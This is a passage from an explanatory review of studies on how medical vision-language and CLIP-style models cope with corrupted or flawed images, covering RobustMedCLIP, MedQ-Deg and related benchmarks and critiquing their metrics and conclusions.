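Averaged over the five datasets, corruption cost MedCLIP about 2 points of accuracy, and the other three existing models gained slightly. These figures don't support Imam and colleagues' conclusion that existing models degrade severely under corruption. RobustMedCLIP lost 15 points because it was the only model with much accuracy to lose.

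Some models were probably giving the same answer for every image. UniMedCLIP's accuracy on mammograms was 39.57% on clean images and under every corruption, which is the score a model would get by always choosing the less common class. Always choosing the more common class would score 60.43%, so RobustMedCLIP's 60.7% shows almost no skill either. Its 79.4% on clean fundus photographs is no more impressive, because the more common class appears to make up about 79% of those images.

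In a second test, on MedMNIST images, corruption did severely reduce the accuracy of an existing model, MedCLIP. The model, which trained mainly on chest X-rays, classified 80.1% of the clean pneumonia X-rays correctly but only 53.4% of the corrupted ones. Its accuracy was 78.7% under brightness changes and 37.9% under pixelation.

The paper's main score is a model's corruption error divided by CLIP's, and a model that ignores the image can do well on it. On breast ultrasound, UniMedCLIP scored 73.08% under all conditions, again probably by always choosing one class. Its normalised error was 65%, better than RobustMedCLIP's 79%.

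The paper calls this second test MedMNIST-C, but its blood cell results include noise and zoom blur, which Di Salvo and colleagues do not list for that dataset. The researchers probably used another version of the benchmark, so their scores are not comparable with the original ones.

### What did RobustMedCLIP's extra training recover?

RobustMedCLIP starts from BiomedCLIP and trains only a small part of the image encoder, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weights $W$ stay fixed, and training adjusts two narrow matrices whose product is added to them:

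$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. At the rank of 16 used here, $A$ and $B$ together contain 24,576. In total, the method trained about 1% of the model's 87 million parameters.

Imam and colleagues call this few-shot tuning, a term that usually means a handful of examples per class, but they used up to 10% of each training set. That is about 1,200 clean images for blood cells and 9,200 for retinal OCT. The table shows how the number of training images affected accuracy on blood cells.

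| Share of training set | Approximate number of images | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BiomedCLIP) | 0 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 120 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| 3% | 360 | 66.5 | 32.2 |
| 7% | 840 | 73.3 | 44.8 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 80.1 | 42.7 |

Tuning helped a great deal overall, but accuracy did not improve equally on clean and corrupted images. Tuning on 3% of the training set instead of 1% raised clean accuracy by 20 points and corrupted accuracy by only 1. Increasing the share from 7% to 10% raised clean accuracy by 7 points but lowered corrupted accuracy by 2.

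The fully tuned model was still fragile under some corruptions. On blood cells, it scored 67.6% under brightness changes, 32.3% under Gaussian noise, 24.1% under pixelation and 19.1% under impulse noise. On OCT scans, Gaussian noise lowered its score by only about 4 points, while pixelation lowered it by 39.

The comparison also favours RobustMedCLIP, because the other models had no tuning on these datasets in this study. Tuning those models, or training an ordinary ResNet, on the same images would show whether RobustMedCLIP's design makes it more robust. The results also don't settle whether transformers are more robust than ResNets, although the paper says they are. The ResNet version of RobustMedCLIP started from different weights than the transformer version and reached only 16.7% on clean blood-cell images, so it had barely learned the task.

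Some of the results on MedMNIST images are hard to explain. RobustMedCLIP classified 46.5% of clean OCT images correctly, but 64.9% of those with motion blur and 65.9% of those with brightness changes. When sorting clean fundus photographs into five disease grades, its accuracy was 12.8%, below both chance (20%) and untuned CLIP (31%).

### Asking general models for a diagnosis

Models that answer questions also have an image encoder, but its output feeds into a language model that writes a reply. This makes them more flexible, because the user can ask for a diagnosis, an explanation or an opinion on image quality.

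Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested the vision-language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two versions), Llama 3.2 and MedGemma, which is a medical model, along with BiomedCLIP. The models had to classify images as normal or diseased in three tasks, which covered brain tumours on MRI, macular disease on OCT and lung infections on chest X-ray. Each task had 100 normal images and 100 with disease.

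The researchers added five artefacts to the images: noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. Weak artefacts left an image readable, while strong ones were meant to make it unusable. The correct response to an unusable image was to say that its quality was too poor.

| Task | Average accuracy, clean | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
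| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the models were not far above chance even on clean images. The changes are relative to clean accuracy and amount to roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. Some individual results were much worse; for example, weak noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%.

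Accuracy sometimes rose when the images got worse. When weak noise was added to brain MRI scans, BiomedCLIP's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.1%, but the share of tumours it found fell from 95% to 78%. The test had 100 images with tumours and 100 without, so the model missed about 17 more tumours and raised about 23 fewer false alarms, which a hospital might well consider a worse result.

Other gains may be partly due to chance. Cropping raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on MRI by 13%, and uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's by 9%. The 95% confidence interval for a single accuracy extends about 5 or 6 points either way. For both gains, Cheng and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, which seem too small for 200 images. They may have treated 1,000 resampled results as independent data.

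The models' ability to flag bad images depended on the type of artefact. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none of the strongly rotated ones. Rotation is a questionable test because a doctor can turn the image back. The average detection rates are therefore low partly because the models missed images that may still have been usable.

The wording of the request also mattered. The newer version of Claude flagged 5% of noisy MRI scans when it had to reply in a fixed format and 63% when it could answer more freely. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not always help. On chest X-rays with weak motion artefacts, GPT-4o found 81% of disease cases with the fixed format and 33% with step-by-step reasoning. MedGemma's reasoning contradicted its conclusion for 20% of clean X-rays and 43% of those with weak motion artefacts.

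### Can these models judge image quality?

A hospital might use a vision-language model to check images before anyone relies on them. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open models, five medical and 11 general, to rate MediMeta-C images from 1 to 5.

Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, to 2.65, while brightness changes lowered it by only 0.8%. Pixelation affected OCT scans most, lowering their ratings by 34.4%. Pixelation was also one of the most harmful corruptions for RobustMedCLIP on blood cells and OCT, but this doesn't mean that ratings predict correct diagnoses. No experts rated the images, so it is unclear how much the scores should have fallen.

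Some ratings rose when they should have fallen. Impulse noise raised InternVL-14B's ratings of one set of mammograms by 31%. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model may have mistaken the specks of noise for features such as calcifications, small mineral deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer.

The researchers also added a sentence about the image's origin to the request. Saying that a clean image came from a world-class institution raised the average rating by 17%, while saying it came from an old device lowered it by 15%. InternVL-8B's ratings of one set of mammograms rose by 96% on average across all the added sentences, flattering or not, so that model may have been reacting to any extra text, regardless of its content.

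This sensitivity makes the ratings hard to use as an automatic quality check. The model is supposed to judge the image it receives, even though an old scanner may produce worse images. A hospital that uses a model this way should test the exact prompt it plans to use and leave out details of the device or institution.

### MedQ-Deg's larger test

MedQ-Deg contains 24,894 question-answer pairs and covers MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, skin images, tissue slides and endoscopy. Liu and colleagues took the questions from three existing benchmarks and gave each one several possible answers. Most questions ask for a diagnosis, but others ask the model to identify an organ, count objects or choose a treatment.

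The evaluation covered 40 models: 9 commercial, 21 open general-purpose and 10 medical. The test images were either clean or corrupted at one of two levels, which radiologists had set according to how usable the images remained. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Clean | Mild | Severe | Loss at severe level, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (78B) | 74.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 5.4 |
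| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 6.0 |
| Hulu-Med (14B), medical | 70.0 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 61.0 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 52.9 | 6.8 |
| Janus-Pro (7B) | 45.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 3.1 |
| Average of all 40 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 5.8 |

Medical training did not make models more robust on average. Under severe corruptions, commercial models lost 5.7 points, while open general models and medical models each lost 5.8. Losses also did not shrink steadily with newer models from the same company. GPT-4o lost 7.3 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4.0, GPT-5 lost 6.0 and GPT-5.1 lost 6.4.

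All 40 models, like those in the other tests above, date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be more accurate on clean images, but these results are a poor guide to how much accuracy they would lose on corrupted ones.

The 18 corruptions fall into five groups. The next table gives the average results for all 40 models, with the mild and severe levels combined.

| Group | Corruptions | Accuracy (%) | Loss in points |
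|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | CT with missing X-ray angles (two types); MRI with uneven brightness, undersampling or ghosting; blood cells or dark spots on slides | 54.2 | 5.4 |
| Motion | Rotation, shift | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, low-dose CT noise | 57.1 | 3.2 |
| Resolution and blur | Low resolution, motion blur, Gaussian blur, bubbles on slides | 59.2 | 3.0 |
| Intensity | Brightness, exposure, contrast | 63.5 | 2.0 |

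About 91% of the images in the motion group are simply rotated, while motion blur is in the resolution and blur group and ghosting is classed as an artefact. The 4.6-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how the models cope with a patient moving during a scan. It is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that rotation reduced accuracy in all their tasks, possibly because the models had trained mostly on images with a standard orientation.

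Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts caused the largest loss because everyday training images don't contain them. This is plausible, but the artefact group covers only CT, MRI and tissue slides, whereas the intensity group covers all seven modalities. The difference in loss may therefore partly come from the images and questions in each group. A fairer comparison would apply several corruptions to the same CT scans and ask the same questions each time.

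### Is this a collapse?

Corruption lowers accuracy by an average of 5.8 points, so about 6 more answers in 100 are wrong, on top of the 38 that were already wrong with clean images. Liu and colleagues describe a "cliff effect" between the mild and severe levels and a severe accuracy collapse, but an average loss of this size is hard to call a collapse. It is still a serious problem for a medical tool, and losses on particular tasks can be much larger than the average.

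Low clean accuracy also limits how far scores can fall. If every question had four options, guessing would give 25%, so Janus-Pro would start only 20 points above chance and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46 points above. Janus-Pro's 3.1-point loss would remove about 15% of its margin and Gemini's 6.2-point loss about 13%, so Janus-Pro's smaller loss doesn't mean it is more robust.

The same problem affects the comparison between tasks. The paper calls treatment reasoning the most resilient skill because accuracy on it fell least. But accuracy on those questions averaged only 19.8% on corrupted images, about what a model would get by guessing among five options. Some models scored zero, perhaps because the scoring software, which marked a reply wrong if it found no answer letter, didn't recognise their answers. There were also only 148 treatment questions with corrupted images, compared with more than 12,000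 on diagnosis.

The evidence for a sudden drop in performance is also weak because there are only two corruption levels, and there is no reason to think they are evenly spaced. The radiologists' thresholds give reason to expect a larger loss at the severe level even without a sudden drop. Detecting one would require testing more levels between the two.

### How MedQ-Deg measures confidence

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models become less certain as images get worse. They put each question to a model ten times, with a setting that lets its answers vary, and measured how often the answers agreed. They did not ask the models to state their confidence.

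If $p_i$ is the share of replies that choose option $i$, and there are $K$ options, the confidence score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

The score is 1 minus a fraction, the entropy of the replies divided by its largest possible value. Ten identical answers score 1. With four options, an eight-two split between two answers scores 0.64, and a five-five split scores 0.5.

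The calibration shift is the average confidence minus the accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence. All the models were overconfident at every level, and the shift grew as the images became more corrupted. The researchers call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the idea that people with little ability overestimate themselves.

The result suggests that checking whether repeated answers agree is a poor way to detect errors. A hospital that asked a model the same question several times could get the same wrong answer each time. In one example, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT image but missed it, with a similarly high confidence score, when the image had artefacts from missing X-ray angles.

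However, subtracting accuracy from this score is not a standard test of calibration. Suppose a model gives its main answer in eight of ten replies to every question and the same alternative in the other two, and its main answer is right 80% of the time. The main answer's share of replies equals its accuracy, but the calibration shift would be 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16, which counts as underconfidence. The size of the published gaps is therefore hard to interpret.

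Overconfidence can also grow even when confidence falls. If accuracy falls by 6 points and confidence by 4, the gap between them widens by 2. Liu and colleagues found that less accurate models tended to have larger gaps, but the gap is calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so this would happen even if all models gave equally consistent answers.

The models also could not flag problems with an image, because the instructions allowed them to give only the letter of an answer. Claude's results in the earlier study show how much a fixed format can reduce warnings about image quality. A direct test would let the models decline to answer and check whether they declined more often on images that led them to wrong answers.

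### Do the losses match those on real images?

Cheng and colleagues ran a small test on eye photographs with real faults, in which models had to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. GPT-4o was the most accurate on good photographs, at 73.1%, and correctly identified 96% of the healthy eyes. Together, these figures imply that it found only about half of the diseased ones. Most models did worse on photographs with mild faults. MedGemma's accuracy fell by a relative 41%, although it flagged 78% of the unusable photographs.

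This is useful evidence that real faults can cause large losses in performance, but the good and flawed photographs were different images, so differences between the patients, such as how advanced their disease was, could explain part of the drop. The results are also imprecise because there were only 50 healthy and 50 diseased eyes at each usable quality level.

Liu and colleagues compared simulated faults with 2,000 real flawed images. Models ranked similarly on both, and the two kinds of image overlapped on a feature map. Neither result shows that simulated and real faults reduce accuracy by the same amount.

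Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% on clean images, and simulated corruption lowers each score by 6 points. If real faults lowered each by 20 points, the ranking would be the same, but the benchmark would have underestimated the loss by 14 points. The feature map can't rule this out, because a network can represent two images similarly even if only one hides a small lesion.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 led the ranking check on both real and simulated images, but in the main results for severe corruption, InternVL3 (78B) had the highest accuracy and GPT-5 came sixth. The check may have used different questions, fewer models or a different way of averaging, so its stable ranking may not apply to the accuracy figures above.

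A better check would use pairs of real images from the same patient, one clear and one flawed, with the same question for both. Olsson and colleagues produced such pairs by taking MRI scans of volunteers while they lay still and while they nodded. X-ray departments could supply others by keeping rejected images with the retakes that replaced them. If a model lost about as much accuracy on the flawed images as it did under a matching simulated corruption, the size of the losses in MedQ-Deg would be easier to trust.
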